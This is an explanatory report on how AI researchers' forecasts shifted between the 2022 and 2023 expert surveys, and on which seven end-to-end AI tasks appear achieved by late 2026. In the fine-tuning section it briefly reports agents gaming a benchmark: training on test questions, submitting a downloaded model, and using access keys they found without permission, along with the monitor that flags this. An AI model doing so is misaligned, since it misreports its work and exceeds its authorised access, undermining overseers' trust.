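The analysts used Yuen's test, which compares the trimmed means of two groups. Suppose nine people say that a machine-written best-seller is 2, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 10, 15 and 40 years away, and a tenth person says "never", which the analysts record as 100 million years. The ordinary mean is about ten million years. If the analysts drop the two lowest and two highest answers, which is a common amount of trimming, the mean of the rest is 8.2 years.

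The test divides the change in the trimmed mean by its standard error:

T = (M₂₀₂₂ − M₂₀₂₃) / √(E₂₀₂₂² + E₂₀₂₃²)

M is the trimmed mean wait in each survey and E is the standard error of that mean. For the best-selling novel, the wait shortened by 6.06 years and T was 3.59, so the standard error of the change was about 1.7 years. Grace and colleagues used resampling to estimate how often a T this far from zero would occur if the two trimmed means were really equal. This proportion, the p-value, was 0.0038 for the novel, or about one time in 260.

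Seven of the 32 repeated tasks had p-values below 0.05:

| Task | Years nearer | 95% confidence interval | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *New York Times* best-seller | 6.06 | 2.42 to 9.70 | 0.0038 |
| Translate speech learned from subtitles | 2.70 | 0.77 to 4.63 | 0.0072 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2.74 | 1.06 to 4.41 | 0.0116 |
| Questions with no definite answer | 5.00 | 1.11 to 8.90 | 0.0258 |
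| Beat the fastest runners over 5 km | 3.54 | 0.29 to 6.80 | 0.0362 |
| Video of a scene from a new angle | 1.90 | 0.15 to 3.65 | 0.0366 |
| Easily googled open-ended questions | 2.25 | 0.19 to 4.32 | 0.0398 |

If no wait had changed, about 1.6 of the 32 tasks would have p-values below 0.05 by chance. Seven or more would do so only about once in a thousand tries if the tests were independent, though they aren't quite independent because each respondent answered questions about several tasks. None of the seven passes the usual correction for running 32 tests, which requires a p-value below 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. So it is fairly clear that respondents expected shorter waits for some tasks, but much less clear which ones.

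Forecasts for the other 25 tasks may have changed too. In 2022 only about 50 people per task answered in this framing, and the confidence intervals for the change are often very wide. For the Putnam competition, the interval runs from about five years further away to almost 11 years nearer.

The differences are in years ahead, not calendar years, since Grace and colleagues describe the same test for HLMI as a comparison of the "predicted time until" a 50% chance. The surveys were about 15 months apart, so a predicted wait had to shorten by more than 1.25 years for the date to move earlier. This makes the results weaker evidence for earlier dates than they first appear. Only novel writing has a confidence interval entirely above 1.25 years, though transcription and the questions with no definite answer come close.

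Across all 32 tasks in this framing, the forecasts moved an average of 1.6 years nearer. After subtracting the time that passed between the surveys, the calendar date moved about 0.4 years earlier. The published test statistics imply a standard error of roughly 0.3 years for the average change, so these answers are compatible with no overall move to earlier dates. The pooled forecasts, which include both framings, moved somewhat more.

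The wait for HLMI, by contrast, shortened by 12.49 years in the same test (confidence interval 7.58 to 17.39 years), and this result would remain significant after any ordinary correction. The framing doesn't explain the change either. As Grace and colleagues point out, even the more cautious fixed-years respondents in 2023 put HLMI 34 years ahead, sooner than the 37 years for both framings combined in 2022.

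### Do the changes fit ChatGPT and GPT-4?

In their preprint, Grace and colleagues describe the period before the 2023 survey as an eventful year of broad progress. They list ChatGPT, GPT-4, Google's Bard, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and the first two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They don't claim that these systems caused the dates to move earlier, but many readers will assume so.

The timing fits this explanation well. The HLMI date had barely moved in the six years before the 2022 survey (Grace 2022), and it then moved 13 years earlier in the next 15 months.

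If language models were the cause, tasks that a chatbot could do, or nearly do, should have moved more than the others. On average they did:

| Group of tasks | Number | Average years nearer, 2022 to 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Writing and music | 4 | 3.1 |
| Language and questions | 9 | 2.5 |
| Robotics | 3 | 1.3 |
| Images and video | 3 | 1.1 |
| Games | 8 | 1.0 |
| Code, mathematics and science | 5 | 0.5 |

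The 13 tasks in the first two groups came 2.7 years nearer on average. The other 19 came only 0.9 years nearer, which is less than the time between the surveys. The gap of 1.8 years has a standard error of about 0.55 by a rough calculation that treats the tasks as independent, so it is probably not a fluke. (Groupings made after the results are known do tend to look a little better than they should.)

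Many of the individual results fit too. Answering questions that have no definite answer, which is close to what people use chatbots for, came five years nearer, and writing simple Python code came 2.5 years nearer. By contrast, the laundry milestone came only 0.7 years nearer and Angry Birds 0.2, while the milestones for LEGO, StarCraft and all Atari games moved slightly further away.

The expected wait for the history essay shortened by only 1.2 years, and its date moved slightly later, even though it is perhaps the task that the public most associates with ChatGPT. The essay was probably already one of the tasks expected soonest in 2022, so its wait couldn't have shortened by much.

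The two-legged running race is harder to explain. Its date moved 3.5 years earlier, more than any other task except the novel and the questions with no definite answer, yet chatbots don't help a robot run through a city. Language models may have made researchers more optimistic about AI in general, but then the dates for laundry and LEGO should have moved too. Or respondents may have seen progress in walking robots, which matters more for running than for handling cloth or small bricks.

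The change for the race could also be chance. One or two of the seven low p-values are probably false positives, and the race could plausibly be one of them. Its date may not have moved more than laundry's did, since the two changes differ by 2.9 years with a standard error of about 2.5. The contrast with LEGO is a little stronger, at 4.0 years with a standard error of about 2.0.

Transcribing noisy speech and making a video from a new angle don't fit an explanation based on chatbots very well either. They would fit a broader explanation, that many systems based on large neural networks improved at about the same time. The survey can't show which explanation is right, or whether researchers were responding to new technical results or to their own use of ChatGPT.

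Answers to some other questions about the pace of progress changed little between 2022 and 2023. The share of respondents who said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there rose only from 56% in 2022 to 60% in 2023, and had been 67% in 2016. The median answers about an "intelligence explosion", in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress after HLMI arrives, were the same in both years. This makes it less likely that the earlier dates came from a general change of mood.

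### Could different respondents explain it?

The two surveys mostly reached different people, so the shift could reflect who answered. The most obvious difference is that Grace and colleagues added four venues in 2023.

To check whether the four added venues caused the 13-year shift, the survey team divided the 2023 participants into those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML (58%) and those who had published only at the added venues. The two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months. If the added venues had caused the shift, the NeurIPS and ICML authors would still have given a date near 2060.

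The groups differed by less than 0.6 years on 30 of the 32 repeated tasks. The exceptions were telephone banking, at 1.3 years, and all Atari games, at 4.5 years. Since the added group made up 42% of participants, it could have moved the telephone banking date by about half a year and the Atari date by almost two years. The table does not make clear which group gave the later dates.

Some of these differences are suspiciously small. For publishable theorems, the two groups' dates were apparently less than a month apart, though both were more than 20 years away. Each group would have had only 100 to 150 respondents, so random variation alone should usually produce a larger gap. The published figures may not be simple differences between median dates, which makes the check weaker evidence than it appears. A more direct test would compare the 2022 answers with the 2023 answers from NeurIPS and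 ICML authors alone.

#### Payment and other changes

The $50 payment may have brought in people who would not otherwise have answered the survey. If those people were less interested in AI's future, they might have given later dates, which would have made the shift to earlier dates look smaller than it was. Nobody knows whether they gave later dates.

The paid and unpaid pilot groups were too small to settle this for individual tasks. Each had about 1,000 people, and even a 15% response rate would have produced only about 15 answers per task.

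The share of respondents who finished the survey also rose, from 73% in 2022 to 95% in 2023. If the people who gave up in 2022 had tended to expect AI sooner, their absence would have made some of the 2022 dates too late. AI Impacts also says it made "some changes to the order and flow of the questions" in 2023. Earlier questions can affect later answers, so this could have contributed, though it is hard to see why it would affect the dates for novels and not those for laundry.

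#### Who chose not to reply

Researchers in industry were underrepresented in 2023, as were women and highly cited researchers. (The preprint describes the 61% figure for industry as a comparison with the base response rate, but the journal version corrects this to a comparison with non-respondents.)

Participation bias could have caused the shift only if it changed between the surveys. If industry researchers expect AI sooner and were equally underrepresented in both years, both sets of dates would be too late by about the same amount. The journal version gives detailed comparisons with non-respondents for 2023 but not for 2022, so such a change remains possible.

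The possible size of such an effect can be estimated for geography, the one characteristic that Grace and colleagues clearly linked to HLMI dates. People who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than the others, and they made up about 39% of the 2023 respondents who gave a region. Even in the wholly unrealistic case that the 2022 survey included none of them, their arrival would have moved the average by only about four years. A realistic change in the mix would explain a year or so at most.

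#### The public debate about AI risk

Public discussion of AI also changed between the surveys. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments, and in May many prominent researchers signed a statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Governments began to discuss regulation. These changes could have affected the 2023 survey in two ways.

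There is little sign that dates moved earlier because people alarmed about AI had become more likely to reply. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the average probability fell from 14% to 9%. The invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, although they linked to the earlier surveys.

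Second, researchers may have moved their dates earlier because respected colleagues were predicting that human-level AI would arrive soon. This is harder to rule out. It would affect forecasts of human-level AI, the subject of the debate, much more than forecasts for StarCraft or LEGO, and the dates for HLMI and the full automation of labour did move much further than those for single tasks. It also isn't really separate from the ChatGPT explanation, since the debate was largely a reaction to the new language models.

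### Did the survey ask respondents for their reasons?

Grace and colleagues report no results from a question about why respondents chose their dates. In the closest question, about the causes of AI progress, respondents estimated how much slower the past decade's progress would have been with half as much funding, research effort, training data or algorithmic progress, or with a smaller fall in the cost of computing. On average, they thought the cost of computing mattered most, but that doesn't show that this belief led anyone to change their forecasts.

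In the introduction to the 2022 questionnaire, AI Impacts told respondents that many questions involved substantial uncertainties and asked for their "current best guesses". Many respondents probably had no worked-out reason for answering eight years instead of six for the pop song milestone.

Any cause must therefore be inferred from the timing and from which tasks moved. These are decent evidence that language models played a large part, since the main alternative explanations don't account for why dates for writing and language tasks moved more than those for games. But they don't show how much of the shift language models caused. To find out, the organisers would have needed to survey the same people again and ask why their answers had changed, or to show some respondents examples of what recent models could do and compare their dates with everyone else's.

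### Why did HLMI move 13 years and the tasks only one?

The dates for most of the tasks could not move much earlier, because a median date can't fall before the survey. A task dated 2027 in the 2022 survey could have moved at most four years earlier in 2023, whereas the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was almost four decades away.

The forecasts for HLMI and the full automation of labour show this effect within a single question. For HLMI, the date for a 50% chance moved 13 years, but the date for a 10% chance moved only two:

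| Forecast | Years ahead, 2022 survey | Years ahead, 2023 survey | Wait shortened by | Date moved earlier by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 7 | 4 | 43% | 2 years |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 38 | 24 | 37% | 13 years |
| Full automation, 10% chance | 28 | 14 | 50% | 13 years |
| Full automation, 50% chance | 142 | 93 | 35% | 48 years |

(These waits come from the published calendar dates. Grace and colleagues give the 2022 wait for a 50% chance of HLMI as 37 years, and the difference is probably rounding.)

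The four changes are much more alike as percentages of the wait, and the gap between the tasks and HLMI is smaller too. Judging by the published limits on their dates, the repeated tasks were at most about seven years ahead on average in the 2023 survey. The average task had come about two years nearer, so its wait had shortened by at least a fifth, and perhaps by a quarter. HLMI's wait shortened by a larger share, but the difference is far smaller than the thirteenfold difference between the changes in calendar dates.

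The shape of a forecast also affects how far its date moves. In the fixed-years framing, the average probability of HLMI rises by only about one percentage point a year between 20 and 40 years ahead. An exponential forecast for a task with a median of five years rises by about seven points a year around its median. If respondents raised both probabilities by seven points, the task's date would move one year earlier and the HLMI date about seven years earlier.

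Some distant forecasts hardly moved, so lack of room doesn't explain everything. In 2023, publishable theorems were still forecast to be 22 years away, and truck driving, one of the survey's occupations, about 12. Both waits were almost unchanged in Yuen's test. If they had fallen by the same percentage as HLMI's, the wait for theorems would have dropped by about eight years and the wait for truck driving by more than four. Both drops are outside the confidence intervals, which extend only to falls of 7.2 and 2.4 years. The comparison is a little unfair because waits in the fixed-probabilities framing tend to be shorter to begin with, but the wait for truck driving in particular seems not to have changed.

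HLMI may have moved further partly because it covers every task. Before ChatGPT, a researcher could easily have expected each kind of work to need its own system and years of separate effort. A single model that could write essays, explain jokes and produce code made it easier to believe that one line of research might cover most of them. That would be a good reason to predict an earlier date for HLMI without changing the date for Angry Birds. But this is only a guess about what respondents were thinking, and it doesn't explain why they left their dates for theorems unchanged.

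The 2022 forecast for the full automation of labour may have been unusually late, which would explain some of the 48-year drop in 2023. The date was 2138 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey, and only 202 people answered the question in 2022. The 2023 date is 22 years earlier than the 2016 date. The HLMI date was almost the same in 2016 and 2022, so an unusually late 2022 forecast can't explain its fall.

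## Have the seven end-to-end tasks been done by the end of 2026?

AI systems have almost certainly done three of the seven tasks: fine-tuning a language model, patching a security flaw and solving a long-standing problem in mathematics. A leading lab's AI system could probably also build the payment website and, on a lenient reading of the tasks, complete the replication and the research paper. No robot is known to have wired a house.

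Nobody officially decides whether these tasks have been done, so the only way to judge is to compare public evidence with each description. A task counts as *shown in public* if a published result meets its wording. It counts as *probably feasible* if no result clearly does, but related results suggest that a leading lab could do it within a year. Fine-tuning and mathematics have the most evidence. The verdicts on the other five tasks are more tentative because they rest on a few results, some from 2025.

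### Fine-tuning a language model

The closest public test covers post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model, which only continues text, into one that answers questions and follows instructions. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents (language models that can run commands, write files and search the web) a small raw model, a benchmark to improve on, one H100 graphics processor and ten hours, but no training data, starter code or settings. The rules allow no human interaction, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page, which tracks the public leaderboard.

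In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma 3 4B at HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The agent found training data online, wrote a training script and filtered out examples that resembled the benchmark's questions. Its first training run was too slow and timed out after almost six hours. It then cut the data from about 203,000 examples to 20,000, trained again, and tracked down a missing file that stopped the finished model from loading. After 9 hours and 20 minutes, the score had risen from zero to 37.3%. The agent's model calls cost $4.62.

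That run meets nearly every condition in the survey's description. The agent's instructions were probably longer than one sentence, since they had to include the rules, but they didn't cover how to train the model.

Some of the gains in these tests are less impressive than they look, because raw models often fail by not answering in the expected format. They scored 8.5% on GPQA, a multiple-choice science test on which guessing would give 25%. Adding worked examples to the prompt, with no training, raised the average over all seven benchmarks from 7.5% to 18.1%. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%, and Rank and colleagues wrote that no agent consistently beat the worked examples.

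Later agents did. *TrainExplorer* (November 2026) gives results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which appear here beside the scores for raw models and for the official releases, which the models' developers post-trained themselves. All figures are percentages averaged over four small models.

| Benchmark | Raw models | Raw models with worked examples | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Official releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
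| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 29.2 |
| Arena-Hard (creative writing) | 1.3 | 7.2 | 26.4 | 70.2 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 94.4 | 85.0 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 30.1 | 36.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 69.5 | 87.0 |
| HealthBench (health advice) | 9.5 | 19.1 | 27.4 | 43.3 |
| HumanEval (short Python exercises) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 64.0 | 71.5 |
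| Weighted average | 7.5 | 18.1 | 36.2 | 51.1 |

GPT-5.6 Sol beat the worked examples on all seven benchmarks, so better formatting is unlikely to explain all of its gains. The survey required an improvement on only one benchmark metric, chosen in advance.

The benchmark is also stricter about cheating than the survey. Rank and colleagues caught agents training on the test questions, submitting a finished model they had downloaded, and generating data without permission, using access keys they had found. A separate language model checks for the first two kinds of cheating, and any run it flags gets only the raw model's score.

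The respondents may have pictured a system that produces a model people would want to use, and the evidence that this harder task has been done is mixed. The official releases average 51.1%, compared with 39.0% for the purpose-built *TrainExplorer* system. The official models also have to be good at many things, while each agent trains for a single benchmark.

Agents also still make mistakes that a careful engineer would catch. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu et al., 2026) describes frontier agents that left the end-of-text setting wrong, so the trained model didn't stop writing when it should have. Others tried one training recipe after another without checking the model's errors, or failed to submit the final model in the required format. *TrainExplorer* reports that agents also tend to stick with the first training method they choose.

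Training can reduce these weaknesses. Gao and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on 1,240 records of successful post-training work. Its score on the benchmark rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above the 27.8% they measured for GPT-5.5. They made the job easier by downloading useful datasets beforehand, but they did this for every model they themselves tested. So this ability is no longer confined to the largest companies' models.

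The most sophisticated example had more human help. In *AutoMaster* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra improved a nine-billion-parameter model by deciding how a stronger "teacher" model should behave and which of the teacher's solutions the smaller model should learn from. The smaller model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, rose from 25.5% to 35.6%. Training on randomly chosen successful solutions from the same teacher raised it to only 26.6%. People had already chosen the teacher, the pool of 1,000 tasks, the number of training examples and the training recipe.

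Under the survey's wording, fine-tuning had been shown in public by March 2026, although no agent has been shown to match an official release across the board without help.

### An unsolved problem in mathematics

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The question is whether, under the equations for fluid flow, a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), it can. A year earlier, the experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute were divided over whether AI would solve any Millennium problem by 2040.

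OpenAI's approach was very close to the survey's description, in which the system receives a list of old problems and has to solve one. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes the company as saying that it set the model to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that up to 10,000 agents at a time exchanged 2.7 million messages over about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

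#### Did the system work without more input from humans?

The seven tasks do not seem to have been entirely completed. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* describes an earlier stage in which nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, a related and somewhat easier case. After they succeeded, OpenAI put roughly 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes. If staff made that decision, they directed the system to the most promising problem on the list but didn't supply any mathematics.

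On a strict reading, that counts as more human input, but it matters less for feasibility, the subject of the survey question. The task description sets no limit on cost, so a lab could have put thousands of agents on every problem from the start and left them alone.

There is also a dispute about where the ideas came from. Two mathematicians, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, had already spent almost a year on similar questions and had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI started its own effort after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. The company says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before its release. But according to The Pioneer, OpenAI accepts that its models may have got better partly through anonymised records of the two mathematicians' sessions with its tools.

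If so, the model owed more to people than the announcement suggests. It would still meet the wording, which restricts what humans add after handing over the list and is silent on what the system learned in training. (The same question arose over Codex and the Python task.)

#### Is the proof correct?

The mathematics task has probably been done. OpenAI published a proof with a version in Lean, a language in which software can check every logical step. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find the 166-page manuscript very hard to learn from. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University. That is a serious criticism of the proof's value to mathematics, but the survey task required only a solution.

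Lean confirms that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, but a person still has to confirm that this statement is the real problem. In October a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code doesn't correspond to the argument in its paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, but a different one from the paper's. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

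The result also assumes that the fluid starts at rest and that a smooth outside force drives it. The Clay Mathematics Institute poses the problem in four versions, and OpenAI claims to have solved the two that amount to a disproof. Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force, on 20 November, but Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that nobody outside their team had checked it.

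#### Do other results settle the matter?

The most famous result fits the survey's task less well. Also on 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Anthropic's Claude. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations from the Lean community certified the statement and the proof a day later. The formal proof is about 17 million lines long.

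Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports instead that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that the formal statement matched the real problem. The account of the certification is probably more reliable because it is more specific, describing two independent tools that compared the statement with the standard one in Lean's mathematical library.

But Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him, in his words, and supplied key steps that he says he doesn't fully understand. Most people consider this problem harder than Navier–Stokes, but the work is weaker evidence for the survey's task because a mathematician contributed ideas.

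OpenAI's result on Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind three of the four fundamental forces, covers only half of another Millennium problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November five outside physicists said they were satisfied that the model had proved the theory exists. The other half, the "mass gap", remains open. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, guesses that a proof of it is "pretty far off".

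In October OpenAI also claimed a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension and a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. It released both for experts to study. Either result would satisfy the task as worded if it holds up, because the task isn't limited to the Millennium problems. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI published earlier that month are harder to count toward the task, because the company warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors.

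Solutions to Erdős problems, the hundreds of questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, could also qualify on a literal reading if the problems had been open for a long time. But the problems vary widely in difficulty, and some stayed open mainly because few people had tried them. The verdict no longer depends on them now that there is a Navier–Stokes result to consider.

This task has been demonstrated publicly, with a small reservation about how much staff directed the search. Its loose wording hardly matters now, because OpenAI's system appears to have solved a Millennium problem rather than an easier one.

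### The security flaw and the payment website

The best public evidence on the security flaw task is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched widely used open-source software for flaws and tried to repair them with no human help. DARPA reported that the systems found 54 flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. The systems also found 18 real flaws and produced patches for 11.

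The planted flaws are weak evidence for the survey's task, because the organisers put them there to be found. The 11 patches for real flaws are much stronger evidence. The task requires only one such patch, in a project with more than 100,000 users, and it would be surprising if none of the 11 qualified.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. This shows that maintainers accept such patches, but researchers reviewed each one before submitting it, so the example less clearly meets the condition about human input.

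Respondents to the 2023 survey apparently expected this task to take longer than any other they expected within ten years. The DARPA final took place less than two years after the survey.

The website task is harder to settle, although respondents expected it to be done much sooner. A convincing test would give an agent a written specification, let it work without help, and then have someone check that customers can pay and that the site is secure, since a site can process a test payment correctly and still leak customers' details.

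The indirect evidence is strong, though. An agent that can spend nine hours finding data, writing a training program and repairing its own failures could probably also build a small online shop that uses an existing company to process payments. This is a more familiar kind of programming, with many examples on the web. A human would still have to open the account with the payment company and supply the access keys, but it seems fair to treat those as part of the specification. It is much less certain that an agent could build a marketplace with thousands of sellers that is secure enough to handle real money from the first day.

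### Replicating a study and writing a new one

Starace and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested replication directly in *PaperBench* by asking agents to replicate 20 papers from ICML 2024 without the original code. They graded each attempt against a long list of requirements, and the best agent earned about 21% of the marks. On a smaller set of papers, people who had or were working towards machine-learning doctorates scored 41% after 48 hours, so the marking was strict. The best agent used a model from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what agents could do in 2026.

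More recently, agents have done parts of this task. To build their collection of training exercises, Gao and colleagues had agents go through papers from leading conferences, find each dataset, install the necessary software and get the original evaluation running. This produced 315 working test environments, of which they kept 281. Reproducing a paper's evaluation falls far short of repeating its experiments, but it includes much of the tedious work that makes replication slow.

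An agent could probably replicate at least some published studies by the end of 2026 if it had the original code and data. The evidence that it could do so without them is weaker, and no public result clearly meets the standards of the ML Reproducibility Challenge.

The evidence on new research is mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave research questions from then-unpublished NeurIPS work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. The team repeated one case with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

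Yet some machine-written papers have passed peer review. In 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading conference, with the organisers' agreement. One scored high enough for acceptance, and the company withdrew it. Workshops are much easier to get into than the conferences that host them, and people chose which three papers to submit. Later that year the start-up Intology announced that the main conference of ACL, a leading venue for language research, had accepted a paper by its system Zochi. Intology said people checked the results and helped with the figures and formatting.

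These findings don't really conflict. The researchers who judged the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had worked on the same questions themselves, so they were well placed to notice a weak experiment or a conclusion that didn't follow. A conference reviewer has only a few hours and other papers to review. The survey's standard, a paper that "could be accepted", is closer to the reviewer's test.

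The study-and-paper task is probably feasible if one success among many attempts is enough. If the system has to produce acceptable research most of the time, on whatever question it is given, the two rejected results suggest it can't yet, though that is only two cases.

### Wiring a house

There is no well-known demonstration of a robot installing the electrical wiring in a new home, or coming close. The task covers the whole installation, so a robot that only drilled holes or pulled cable through a prepared wall would not complete it.

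Electricians are expensive, so a company whose robot could do their work would have a strong reason to demonstrate it. The lack of a demonstration is therefore some evidence that this task has not been done, as it was for telephone banking.

### The verdicts

| Task | Median date in the 2023 survey | Best evidence | Verdict at the end of 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment website | 2028 or earlier | Indirect: agents complete long programming projects unaided | Probably feasible for a simple site |
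| Fine-tuning | 2028 or earlier | Agents tested by Rank and colleagues improved small open models without human help | Shown in public |
| Security flaw | 2033 or earlier | 11 patches for real flaws in DARPA's 2025 final | Shown in public, very probably |
| Replication | 2035 | Agents rebuild published evaluations; low scores on *PaperBench* in 2025 | Probably feasible when code and data are available; not clearly shown |
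| House wiring | 2040 | No known demonstration | Not shown |
| Study and paper | 2042 | A few accepted papers with some human help; two results rejected in Kirgis and colleagues' study | Probably feasible as an occasional success; not shown as a reliable ability |
| Unsolved mathematics | 2050 | OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, with Lean code | Shown in public, with a reservation about human direction |

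### Do the early successes refute the forecasts?

One early success doesn't, because some of the 50% chance that a median date of 2050 implies belongs to the first few years. If the forecast for unsolved mathematics had been an exponential curve with a median of 27 years, the chance of success by the end of 2026, about 3.2 years after the survey, would have been:

F(3.2) = 1 − 2^(−3.2/27) ≈ 8%

Someone who gives an 8% chance to each of a hundred events should expect about eight of them to happen. The mathematics result came more than two decades before its median date, but even a forecaster with accurate probabilities would occasionally see a miss that large.

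Several successes are more informative, because their number can be compared with the number the forecasts implied. Using the upper limits for the three dates that aren't known exactly, the same formula gives 36% each for the website and fine-tuning, 20% for the security flaw, 17% for replication, 12% for wiring and 11% for the study and paper. All seven chances add up to an expected 1.4 successes by the end of 2026.

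At least three tasks now look done. If the seven outcomes were independent, the probability of three or more successes would have been about 14%, and of four or more about 3%. Since the survey question was about feasibility, the website arguably counts as a fourth. The replication and the paper would bring the total to six, but only on the lenient readings.

These figures overstate the surprise somewhat. Three of the dates are limits, and the actual dates may have been earlier, which would raise the expected number. A pooled forecast also tends to rise faster at first than an exponential curve with the same median, because it includes predictions from some people who expect success very soon.

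More importantly, the outcomes aren't independent. Nearly all of this progress came from agents based on language models, so a researcher who underestimated them in 2023 would have given dates that were too late for most of the tasks. Three early successes are therefore closer to one large surprise than to three separate ones. They are decent evidence that respondents underestimated how fast AI would improve at work done on a computer, but much weaker evidence that the forecasts were too late in general. Levermore found a similar pattern in the 2016 forecasts, where the tasks AI achieved earlier than expected mostly involved language and code.

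Timing also biases the comparison, because four of the seven median dates are in 2035 or later. An early success could show that one of those forecasts was too pessimistic, but none of them can yet be shown to be too optimistic. Comparing the number of successes with the number expected accounts for this, while listing the milestones reached early does not.

House wiring is the most useful task to watch because it depends least on software. If a robot wires a house long before 2040, the respondents will have underestimated progress in robotics as well as in language models.
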